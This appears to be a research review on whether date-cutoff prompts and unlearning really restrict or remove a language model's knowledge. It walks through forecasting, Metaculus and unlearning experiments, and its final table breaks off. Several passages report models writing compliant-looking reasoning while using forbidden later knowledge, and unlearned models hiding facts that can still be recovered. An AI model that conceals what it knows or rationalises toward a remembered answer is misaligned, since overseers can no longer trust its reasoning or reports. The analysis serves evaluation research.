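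Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider the strongest version of such an assumption, that the prompt works. They argue that nobody can verify this without access to the model's internal computations. A model might appear to respect the date while later knowledge affects its answers in ways the researcher can't detect. They would probably say the same of the figure of 80 matches, because the researcher chose it and the 100 answers would look the same if the true number were 50.

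### What an observer can still learn

An observer who is willing to attach probabilities to the possibilities can learn something from the output. Suppose the observer thinks at first that the never-informed model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to the referendum question. The observer also considers three things that the instructed model might do, and thinks their chances do not depend on the never-informed answer:

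- a 40 percent chance of restriction, which for simplicity means that it gives the never-informed answer
- a 40 percent chance that it ignores the instruction and recalls "yes"
- a 20 percent chance of suppression or role-play, which here both produce "no"

The model outputs "no". If the never-informed answer is "no", the probability of this output is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the never-informed answer is "yes", only suppression or role-play could have produced the output, so the probability is 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the never-informed answer is "no" becomes:

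(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

It has risen from 50 to 75 percent. The observer has also learned that the mechanism is not simple recall, and that restriction is exactly as likely as suppression and role-play together.

A second observer might initially assign a probability of only 10 percent to restriction, 40 percent to recall and 50 percent to suppression or role-play. The two likelihoods are then 0.6 and 0.5, so the same output raises the probability of a never-informed "no" only to about 55 percent. If an observer gives restriction no chance, the likelihoods are equal and the observer learns nothing about the target from the output.

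If the model always outputs its top answer, asking again will produce "no" every time, and the two observers will stay at 75 and 55 percent. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives the general rule. Data can change an observer's beliefs about an unidentified quantity when the observer already thinks it is related to an identified one, but once the identified quantity is known, further data have no effect on those beliefs. Here, the identified quantity is the constrained output, and each observer's starting percentages relate it to the never-informed answer.

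Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this limitation as "no Bayesian free lunch". An observer who starts with proper prior probabilities can always update them, but the data will provide no information about some quantities. Here, if the observer starts with the wrong odds between restriction and its rival explanations, the data cannot correct those odds.

The claim in Corollary 1 that constrained outputs provide "zero information" is therefore true in the sense that the calculation rules out neither answer. It is too strong as a claim about evidence, because an output can make one answer more probable without ruling out the other. Lopez-Lira and colleagues could fairly reply that the observer's probabilities supplied the connection that their framework leaves out.

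They rely on a similar connection themselves when they say that implausibly high accuracy across many questions suggests that date instructions typically fail, which is what they concluded from GPT-4o's near-perfect scores. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right under a date instruction. If the best possible forecaster would be right 80 percent of the time on average, and the questions are independent, it would get at least 98 right with a probability of about 7 in 100 million. A model that remembers 98 percent of the outcomes would score that high about two times in three, so the result is overwhelming evidence against restriction.

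The argument depends on a limit to how good a forecaster could be, which the word "implausibly" implies. The formal framework has no such limit, so it allows for a model that never had the later information and would still have got 98 right. The remark also concerns a different question, whether later information affected the answers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) likewise aims to diagnose this influence rather than remove it. A researcher could be certain that the model had used hindsight and still not know what it would have answered without it.

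A very high score can therefore show that a date instruction failed, but a score of 60 cannot show that the instruction worked, because restriction, suppressed knowledge and role-play can each produce that score.

### Whether the never-informed answer is a single answer

Lopez-Lira and colleagues define the target on the assumption that training is deterministic, so that the same text always produces the same model. In practice, developers start training from random numbers and feed in the text in random batches. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that training twice on the same data can therefore give different models. Of 100 never-informed models, perhaps 70 would answer "no" to the referendum question and 30 "yes".

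One remedy is to use the 70 percent as the target. Another is to keep the random choices of the original training run and ask how that particular model would have turned out if trained on less text. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, distinguishes these two aims and notes that existing methods usually predict the average behaviour of a newly trained model, not how one specific model would have behaved with other data. Removing all the text after 2015 also changes which documents fall into each batch, so a researcher who keeps the random choices still has to decide what counts as the same run.

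A strict cutoff at 2015 would also complicate fine-tuning, because modern chat models learn to follow instructions partly from examples that people wrote in the 2020s. Without these examples, the model might not answer questions properly, but keeping them would let in a little text from after 2015. Lopez-Lira and colleagues find no evidence that training on human feedback extends what a model knows about later events, which is some reason to keep the examples.

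None of this solves the problem with the date instruction, because the version of the proof for random answers also applies to the 70 percent figure and allows any value from 0 to 100. But randomness affects how closely a researcher should expect two models to agree. If two never-informed models that differ only in their random choices disagree on 10 of 100 questions, 10 disagreements between one of them and the instructed model are not evidence that the instruction failed.

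### Training leakage

Ludwig and colleagues are more optimistic about using language models for prediction, largely because they estimate a different quantity. They treat the trained model as fixed and ask whether its average error on a researcher's sample matches its average error on the wider population of interest, so they do not need to know how the model would have behaved after different training.

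Their condition for a valid estimate is "no training leakage". Suppose half of all bills are in a model's training data, but 80 percent of the bills in the researcher's sample are. The model's average error is 0.1 on bills it trained on and 0.3 on the rest. Its average error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 on the sample but 0.20 on all bills, so the sample understates its error.

Their formula gives each text a weight, which measures how much more likely the text's training status becomes once we learn that the researcher sampled it. The weight is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for a bill in the training data and 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6 for one outside it. Multiplying each weight by the error and averaging over all bills gives:

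0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) × 0.3 = −0.06

This is the gap between 0.14 and 0.20. The condition holds when the average is zero. Ludwig and colleagues compare leakage to omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a statistical analysis leaves out something that affects the result.

A researcher can sometimes meet the condition by sampling at random. In one of their examples, a researcher has every economics paper published between 2000 and 2020 and wants to predict citation counts from the abstracts. A random sample of these papers cannot favor those in the training data, so the model's error on the sample is a fair estimate of its error on the whole collection.

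That estimate reflects whatever the model remembers about which papers became famous. It correctly describes how well this model predicts citations for this collection, but not how well it would have predicted them when the papers came out. To measure that, the researcher would need the never-informed model, and random sampling provides no information about that model.

Ludwig and colleagues accept confidential documents as safe if they never entered any public collection, because the model cannot have trained on them. But a model that never trained on a bank's confidential memo from 2007 has still trained on text about the crash that followed, which can affect how it interprets the memo. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this functional lookahead bias.

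They describe their own problem as more fundamental than training leakage. It is more demanding for anyone who wants to measure foresight, but irrelevant to anyone who only wants to know how a given model performs on a given collection. Under both approaches, fixing the model first and then testing it on later events and documents is a safe design.

### A local problem or a general one

Philosophers have long argued that evidence may not be enough to single out one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two forms of this problem. The first, holist underdetermination, goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem and arises because a hypothesis makes predictions only together with background assumptions. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed another planet,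 and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it doesn't exist. W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge.

Language-model tests have this problem too. Ambiguous questions or faulty grading software can also lower a score, but researchers can often check for these causes.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe something closer to contrastive underdetermination, in which rival theories fit the same evidence equally well. Bas van Fraassen's example is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could decide between the two.

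Some philosophers have tried to show that every theory has such rivals by giving a general method for producing them. In one version, the rival to any theory is that powerful beings are manipulating our experience to make the theory seem true. Kyle Stanford objects that this merely repeats Descartes' doubt about an evil demon and poses no special problem for science. The two-world proof is open to a similar complaint, because it also uses a general method to produce a rival for any output, and some of these rivals are as far-fetched as the demon. One example is a never-informed model that gets every easy question from 2015 wrong.

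Philip Kitcher demanded that sceptics produce an actual rival explanation before asking anyone to give up a theory. Suppression and role-play meet this demand. Both are specific explanations, and researchers have trained models to conceal knowledge and prompted others to play characters.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later, because new instruments change what scientists can observe. Their argument applies well to language models, where outputs alone underdetermine the explanation, but not permanently. Corollary 1 covers only the text that one fully trained model produces, not measurements of the model's internal activations or answers from a model that never had the withheld information. A researcher can sometimes obtain either, whereas no instrument will measure the absolute velocity of Newton's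 universe.

Arunkumar and colleagues illustrate the new observations. They asked models whether US economic growth had been above or below 2 percent in a given quarter, providing only the date. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, where guessing gives 0.5. Because the researchers recorded its answers, we can no longer assume whatever answers a proof requires. However, the model has only about 1.55 billion parameters, and a much larger model such as GPT-4o, had it never been trained on the relevant information, might answer differently.

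## Telling a model to ignore what happened after a date

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o an artificial cutoff and asked it for the first official estimate of US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. With the artificial cutoff at the end of 2010, the model put growth on the correct side of 2.5 percent in 97.6 percent of the quarters up to that date and 98.0 percent of the quarters after it. For quarters after the model's real cutoff in October 2023, the figure was 40 percent.

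The 40 percent figure comes from only five or six quarters, so the size of the errors is better evidence. GPT-4o missed the growth rate by an average of 0.05 percentage points between the artificial limit and the real one, and by 0.95 points after the real one. Nobody could forecast thirteen years of growth from 2010 that accurately, so the later figures must have affected the answers, which rules out restriction.

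### Where the limit stands in the prompt

In the version of the test that produced the 98 percent, the system message stated a knowledge cutoff of 31 December 2010 and a current date of 1 October 2023, and the user's message just asked the question. Neither message told GPT-4o to ignore anything, so it had not disobeyed an instruction. The system message even described GPT-4o as an assistant that tries to answer from its recollection of facts.

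In two other versions, the user's message asked GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after 2010, and the model refused most questions about later quarters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated all three versions with limits at the end of 2005 and 2015. The table covers only the quarters after each limit.

| Limit | Message that stated it | Answers | Refusals | Correct, of those answered | Possible accuracy over all questions |
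|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | System only | 71 | 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 2005 | User only | 6 | 65 | 50% | 4–96% |
| 2005 | Both | 8 | 63 | 50% | 6–94% |
| 2010 | System only | 50 | 1 | 98% | 96–98% |
| 2010 | User only | 18 | 32 | 67% | 24–88% |
| 2010 | Both | 13 | 38 | 69% | 18–92% |
| 2015 | System only | 31 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2015 | User only | 6 | 25 | 83% | 16–97% |
| 2015 | Both | 9 | 22 | 56% | 16–87% |

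When the user's message repeats the 2005 limit, the model answers only 8 of the 71 questions and gets 4 right. This 50 percent accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 97 percent it gets without the repetition, which covers all 71 questions. With the repetition, its accuracy over the full set could be anywhere from 5.6 percent (4/71), if it would have got all 63 refused questions wrong, to 94.4 percent (67/71), if it would have got them all right.

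Repeating the limit in the user message changed some of GPT-4o's answers as well as causing refusals. The model got 2 of the 71 quarters wrong with the limit in the system message alone and 4 wrong with it in both messages, so at least two quarters went from a right answer to a wrong one.

The instruction did not make the model forget, since a prompt does not change the parameters and the model gave 69 correct answers in one version of the test. Gating, suppression and role-play all remain possible, and each could explain a refusal. GPT-4o may have compared the quarter in the question with the date limit and refused without using the growth figure. It may have had the figure available and withheld it, or it may have imitated an assistant whose training ended in 2005. The eight answers are just as hard to interpret. They were too high by 0.78 percentage points on average, an error that could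 come from forecasting without foreseeing the financial crisis or from imitating a forecaster who did not foresee it.

### "Use only the supplied facts"

An instruction about sources can produce a similar collapse. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, put 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database, to six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score was F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

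The models averaged 0.299 when asked to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo then told them to use only the provided facts, but filled the space for those facts with a statement that none were available. The average fell to 0.035, and to 0.019 with a reworded instruction. When Canedo supplied facts about an unrelated topic with the same instruction, the average was 0.005, which Canedo attributes to models declining to answer.

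The other prompt still brought out the knowledge, so it would be odd to conclude that the six models had lost it. The date instruction differs mainly in that it seems to be a request to forget, which makes it more tempting to conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Canedo scores a refusal as zero, whereas Lopez-Lira and colleagues exclude refusals from their accuracy figures. Scoring the same replies Canedo's way would lower GPT-4o's accuracy under the 2005 limit from 50 percent to 5.6 percent.

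Canedo also withdrew a finding that came from comparing unlike prompts. He had first compared models given both relevant facts and the strict instruction with models given neither. On questions that needed four steps of reasoning, the facts appeared to lower F1 by 0.338. When both conditions included the strict instruction, the facts raised F1 by 0.147, though 12 questions are too few to show that the benefit is real.

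The economic forecasts show a mismatch of this kind. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o about periods after its real cutoff, they told it that its training data ran to the end of 2025, and it answered every question about growth. When the user's message set an artificial limit, it refused most of the growth questions. Depending on how the prompt describes it, a model may therefore guess without the information or refuse despite having it, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of what information a model has.

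### A limit that moves every day

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on each trading day since 1990. They told it to use no knowledge from after the day before the one in question. Its average error was 0.81 percent, compared with 0.61 percent without that instruction and about 17 percent on days after its real training cutoff. They conclude that the instruction had little effect.

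The comparison with 17 percent is misleading because the limit allowed the model to use the previous day's close, and the index rarely moves far in a day. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the two previous closes for days after GPT-4o's real cutoff, which it could not have memorized, the average error was only 0.64 percent. An error of 0.81 percent is therefore not evidence of hindsight.

The direction of the daily change is better evidence than the index level. GPT-4o got the direction right on 69.6 percent of days under the moving limit, but on only 54.4 percent of the unseen days for which it had the previous closes. The first figure comes from more than 8,000 days, so luck cannot explain the difference. The conclusion that the instruction failed is probably right, but because of this difference rather than the small errors in the index level, since a score refutes restriction only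 if it is better than the permitted information could make it.

### Nine models on forecasting questions

The tests with GPT-4o mostly asked for numbers the model could recite. Li and colleagues used yes/no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where people had given probabilities before the outcomes were known. Of the 477 questions, 201 were settled before the earliest cutoff among the nine models tested, and 276 were settled after the latest. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had special training in step-by-step reasoning. The other six models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

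Each model answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and in each case both directly and after writing out its reasoning. Li and colleagues ran all four combinations three times, averaged the probabilities, and compared Brier scores on the two sets of questions. They argue that if the instruction worked, a model should do no better on events it had seen than on events it had not.

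All nine models did better on the events they had seen. With direct answers, the instruction closed 48 percent of the gap overall, 91 percent on business questions and only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. The remaining difference in Brier score was 0.010 for business and 0.111 for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage fixes elections and wars more firmly in a model's parameters. If 0.010 is the 9 percent that remained for business, the gap before the instruction was about 0.11, so the models had been drawing on memory of those answers too.

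### Whether the later questions were harder

A gap could also arise because the later events were harder to predict. Li and colleagues checked this using the forecasts Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users' Brier scores were 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so people found the two sets about equally difficult.

This check doesn't account for differences in how far ahead the forecasts look. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would forecast every question from 1 January 2023, which is at most about 16 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones. The Metaculus users started from the date each question opened. Some gap might therefore remain even under perfect restriction.

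The strongest control avoids the difficulty by putting the same questions to two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a cutoff of about January 2025 and GPT-5.1 a cutoff of September 2024, so events from the last three months of 2024 fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. On questions about these events, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general. Relative to GPT-5.1, it did about 0.09 better on the questions its training data could help with than on the later ones.

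Li and colleagues also tracked both models' scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's scores worsened abruptly by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek's worsened by about 0.17 at its own. A general rise in difficulty would have affected both models at the same time.

DeepSeek could have done all of this without memorizing outcomes, if it had learned news from October 2024 that made a December result easier to guess. The date instruction told it to use neither kind of knowledge, so using either would mean the instruction had failed.

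The training cutoffs are less exact than this comparison suggests. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. *OracleProto* (2026) warns that a published cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows nothing from after that date, and *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates the cutoff from monthly questions about financial facts instead. An error of a few weeks would make the contrast between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 less clear but could hardly have created it. A cleaner comparison would use models trained only on text up to a chosen date, such as the series in *DatedGPT* (2026).

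### Clean reasoning and leaked knowledge

Reading a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes on the way to an answer, might reveal that it used hindsight. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check traces for internal contradictions and for references to information from after the limit. To test this check, they had people annotate 36 of the traces, and GPT-4o's results matched theirs on 94 percent.

With the date instruction, 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' traces and 98.2 percent of the other models' traces contained no forbidden references. The gap in Brier scores was still 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. The absence of forbidden references in a trace is therefore poor evidence that the forecast is free of hindsight.

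In some traces, the model openly used information from after the cutoff date. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which did not ratify Finland's membership until March 2023. A trace from Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, the model wrote that such ceasefires are rare, started with an estimate of 10 to 20 percent and then forecast 4 percent. A cautious forecaster might have lowered the estimate in the same way without knowing the outcome.

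Li and colleagues believe that the models often know the result and construct an argument that leads to it. They suggest that training teaches a model to produce correct answers together with compliant-looking reasoning, because it rewards both. The gap in their data shows that later knowledge improved the forecasts on average, but it does not show which forecasts were affected or whether the model arrived at the number before the argument.

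The reasoning models also had the larger gap when they answered directly, 0.086 against 0.064. They were better at forecasting unseen events too, so the wider gap means their advantage was even larger on events they had seen. With three models in one group and six in the other, though, reasoning training is only one of several possible explanations for the difference.

### If the gap had closed

If the instruction had worked as hoped, the nine models would have scored no better on the earlier events than on the later ones, where their average Brier score was about 0.24. Restriction would explain that result, but so would suppressed knowledge or role-play. A model that knew every outcome but answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. A model that imitated the Metaculus users well would score about 0.23, as those users did on the earlier questions.

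A model could match the target average score while revealing every outcome. If it gave a probability of 0.51 to everything that happened and 0.49 to everything that did not, each penalty would be 0.49², or about 0.24, but its accuracy would be 100 percent if probabilities above 0.5 counted as "yes". A tester should therefore compare accuracy and the spread of the probabilities as well as the average score, although a model that deliberately favored the wrong outcome on enough questions would pass those checks too.

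The business questions come close to this imagined result, since only 9 percent of their gap remained. But concealment or imitation could also have made the gap that small, so the result doesn't show that date instructions are safe for business forecasts. The remaining gap of 0.111 on geopolitics is stronger evidence against restriction there than the small gap in business is for restriction.

### Facts needed only indirectly

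Questions that do not mention the withheld event can also provide evidence against restriction. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B usually changed their answers when a question asked for a later fact directly, but seldom when the fact affected the answer only through its consequences. A third set of questions asked what words meant before a given date, such as "TikTok" in 2010, when it suggested only the ticking of a clock. The models' definitions moved closer to the old meaning about 70 percent of the time.

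The instruction was much firmer than the system message in the growth experiment. It told the model that its memory ended on a certain day and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, however obvious. Most of the indirect answers still reflected the later event, so a tester who asked only direct questions would have greatly overestimated the instruction's effect.

The measured effect depends heavily on the details of the test. Asai and colleagues reused one of the original study's two instructions and its indirect questions, but kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a date limit. GPT-4o changed its answer to 56.7 percent of these, compared with 14.4 percent in the original study.

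When GPT-4o was asked to reason step by step, the share of indirect questions on which it chose the right answer for the date fell from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the steps brings later facts into the text, where they influence the answer. Yet the original study found that models trained to reason did much better on indirect questions, with OpenAI's o3 changing about half of its answers. Li and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models had the larger gaps.

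These results are compatible because the tests reward different things. On the question about the Tokyo Olympics, knowing about the delay may help a model see what to leave out and name the scheduled year, which is skilled role-play and counts as a success. A tournament question has no equivalent answer from the time for the model to work out, and any knowledge of the result that affects the model's probability improves its Brier score. A model could therefore get better at answering as someone in 2018 would, but no better at forecasting without hindsight.

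Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether named historical events had ever occurred, with date limits set zero to nine years before each event. They used 900 events from the thirteenth century onwards, after checking that the model could date each one. Under the basic instruction, the model gave the required "no" 72 percent of the time. When it first restated its limit and then recalled what was known by that date, the figure rose to 89.5 percent. The remaining "yes" answers are failures of the instruction or, at best, guesses. The "no" answers are harder to interpret, since the model may have recognized the event and denied it.

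### Less leakage without a better forecast

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models to treat a past date as the present and predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year later. They first checked that the model could recall the actual price, since otherwise it could not leak it. They then compared the models' forecasts with those that people made at the time. A forecast counted as leaked if it missed the actual price by less than 3 percent of the starting price.

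When GPT-4o was given only the date, 86.6 percent of its forecasts counted as leaked. Adding a sentence that forbade using later information cut this to 7.2 percent, a rate that luck alone may explain. If a forecaster's errors were spread evenly from −50 to +50 percent of the starting price, 6 percent of the forecasts would fall within the 3 percent margin by chance.

However, GPT-4o's forecasts moved further from those human analysts made at the time, with the average difference rising from 72 to 491 dollars. A few extreme answers could explain the increase, as could prices from before Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla split their shares in mid-2022. In either case, the tester would have removed the visible leakage but been left with forecasts of little use for judging the model's skill.

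Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage, by contrast, fell from 36.2 to 5.9 percent, while its distance from the analysts' forecasts rose only from 78 to 85 dollars. This makes crude suppression less likely, but restriction and role-play both still fit, since a model that had read the analysts' forecasts could imitate them.

### The newest models

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the three most recent models in these experiments for the exact dates of unpredictable events, with the limit set 1, 14 or 30 days before each event. On average, GPT-5.4 gave the true date 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 about 21 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42 percent. Companies have since released stronger models, whose rates may differ.

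When the limit was one day before the event, all three models gave the true date between 44 and 50 percent of the time. When it was 30 days before, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to between 5 and 7 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 41 percent. Ding and colleagues interpret the higher rates at short distances as a sign that models have a weak grasp of exact time boundaries. Guessing might also contribute. Someone who knew nothing of the event but had to date it might well choose a day near the one in the prompt, and with a one-day gap that guess would often be right.

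Telling a model to "Use only information available before" a date led to less leakage than telling it to "Assume today is" that date, and placing the limit before the question worked better than placing it after. GPT-4o was similarly sensitive to which message contained the limit. If the instruction had reliably prevented the use of later knowledge, equivalent versions of it should have had much the same effect.

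Ding and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on critiques that explained whether a proposed answer broke a given limit. Its leakage on the date questions fell from 76.75 to 0.75 percent. They describe the model as able to reuse its existing knowledge while a learned gate flags what is inadmissible, so they do not claim that training erased the dates. Their measure could not have shown erasure, because a model that knew the date but named another would also have counted as free of leakage.

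## Training a model to forget: removed or hidden knowledge

Ding and colleagues did not claim that their training had erased any dates, but developers who use unlearning often need to claim erasure. They train a model further on a forget set, which contains the facts or texts it should lose, and usually also on a retain set of material it should keep.

The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of unlearning entirely by a model's outputs. For every question, the unlearned model should give each possible answer the same probability as the never-informed model, which is retrained without the forget set. A model that still contains the facts but whose outputs show no trace of them meets this definition as well as one that has lost them.

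### What the training rewards

Retraining a large model for comparison costs too much, so developers train towards a substitute goal. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and lowers the probability of the forgotten text. For a question x with the answer y, it minimizes:

log P(y | x)

Suppose the question asks for an author's year of birth and the answer is 1988. The loss is −0.1 when the model gives 1988 a probability of 0.9, −3.9 at a probability of 0.02 and −9.2 at 0.0001. A model that had never learned the answer and guessed evenly among 50 plausible years would give 1988 a probability of 0.02, but under gradient ascent the loss keeps falling as the probability drops further. The model can reach these lower probabilities by avoiding 1988 in particular, which requires it to retain the answer, or by no longer producing sensible years at all.

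Unlearning can also damage knowledge that a model was meant to keep. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, unlearn 100 historical facts. With gradient ascent, its accuracy on those facts fell from 76 percent to zero, but its accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep also fell from 60 percent to zero. When they added a retain set, a method known as gradient difference, accuracy was 47 percent on the facts to be kept and 2 percent on the facts to be forgotten.

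Other methods specify a replacement by training the model to reply "I don't know", to give a wrong answer, or, in RMU, to produce scrambled activations when the forgotten subject comes up. Ren and colleagues classify these methods as intended to suppress knowledge and gradient ascent as intended to remove it. However, they conclude that gradient ascent also mostly hides knowledge, because it only trains the model to have higher error when the forgotten question appears in the prompt.

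One experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Researchers compared a model's activations on questions it was trained to forget, questions it was meant to retain and questions about authors it had never encountered. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen questions still produced similar activations, while the forgotten ones formed a separate cluster. If the model had lost the facts, the forgotten questions should have produced activations like those for the never-seen ones. Placing a forgotten question next to an ordinary one also made the model fail on the ordinary one. The forgotten questions seem to act as a signal to fail, although that signal could remain even if the answers were gone.

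### Evidence for each level of forgetting

Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of forgetting, which are behavioural suppression, weakened representations and true forgetting, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before. To establish the first, a developer has to show that the model fails under the prompts people are likely to use, which means testing more than one wording. Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 different wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong, which raised the measured accuracy for every method they tried. This works for open questions about names, dates and places, but not for four-option questions, where 15 independent random guesses would include at least one right answer about 99 percent of the time.

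To show that the internal representation is weaker, a researcher has to measure the activations before and after unlearning. Removal is the hardest to establish. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition, using the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and the developer had trained the model and then made it unlearn that answer, the final parameters should not be predictably different. In their notation, Y is the answer, θ the parameters after the original training and U the unlearning procedure, and removal means:

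I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing the parameters would not help anyone guess the answer. The definition makes sense only for facts, such as an exact year, that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Nobody can yet read a large model's facts directly from its parameters. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, look for parameters that encode a particular concept and check whether unlearning changes them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies a two-layer network small enough for researchers to inspect the stored knowledge directly. For larger models, most of the evidence about whether knowledge was removed or hidden comes from attempts to recover it.

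If an attempt to recover the knowledge succeeds, the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, provided the attempt did not teach it to the model. Success does not show whether the model had gated the knowledge or suppressed it, and papers on unlearning usually call both "suppression".

### Restoring internal features

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested image classifiers. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on a large image collection, using two datasets with ten classes each. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class from each dataset, birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

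Jang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find what the network used to identify the class. These are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 20 features for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Switching off a class's features in the original network cut accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one, so the features mattered specifically for that class.

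The restoration test shows the same picture to the original and the unlearned network. If a feature has the value o in the original and u in the unlearned network, the test replaces u with:

u + 10(o − u)

A feature with a value of 1 in the original network and 0.2 in the unlearned network becomes 8.2. The rest of the unlearned network then processes the altered activations. Jang and colleagues repeated this at three layers, and the table gives the best of the three results for each method.

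| Method | Birds, after unlearning | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, after unlearning | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 96.9% |
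| UNSIR | 0% | 86.7% | 0% | 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 methods rose above 80 percent on both classes, and Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only hide the class. The "Retrain" result complicates this conclusion. For that method, they fine-tuned the original pretrained network on only the other nine classes, so anything it knew about birds came from pretraining, yet restoration raised its accuracy on birds from 0 to 99.6 percent. They attribute this to features left over from pretraining. If so, the retrained network never fully lacked knowledge of birds.

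But the test may also have supplied the answer, because it inserts and amplifies values from a network that can identify the bird in the picture. Testing a network trained from scratch without any pictures of birds would help to separate these explanations. If restoration also made that network label birds correctly, the high rates would be poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

The low rates are also hard to interpret. Jang and colleagues say that EU-K, which resets whole layers, achieves true deletion, but a network with reset layers might be unable to use the inserted values. With Bad-T, the intervention lowered accuracy on birds at all three layers, so it can disrupt a network as well as restore it.

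These results are for image classifiers, and Jang and colleagues leave language models to future work. Shankar and colleagues describe a related measurement on a language model that had unlearned hazardous biology. When researchers altered its activations but not its parameters, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions returned to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Such a general alteration is unlikely to have supplied the answers to a whole test, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the parameters.

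### Retraining on half of the facts

Researchers have often tested unlearning by retraining the model on the forgotten facts and measuring how quickly it relearns them. Deeb and Roger point out that this test lacks a baseline, since any model will learn facts it is trained on. Fast relearning might mean that the facts were hidden, or just that they were easy to learn.

Their remedy is to split the forgotten facts at random, retrain the model on one part and test it only on the other. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency not to answer, retraining on some facts should weaken that tendency for the rest. The held-out facts must be independent of the retrained ones, so that they can't be worked out from the retraining material. This test goes beyond Corollary 2 of Lopez-Lira and colleagues, which covers only the answers of the fine-tuned model as it stands.

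Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 100 facts, each with a four-option question. A researcher retrains the model on 50 of them and does the same to the original model and to a never-informed one. The numbers of correct answers on the 50 held-out facts are:

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
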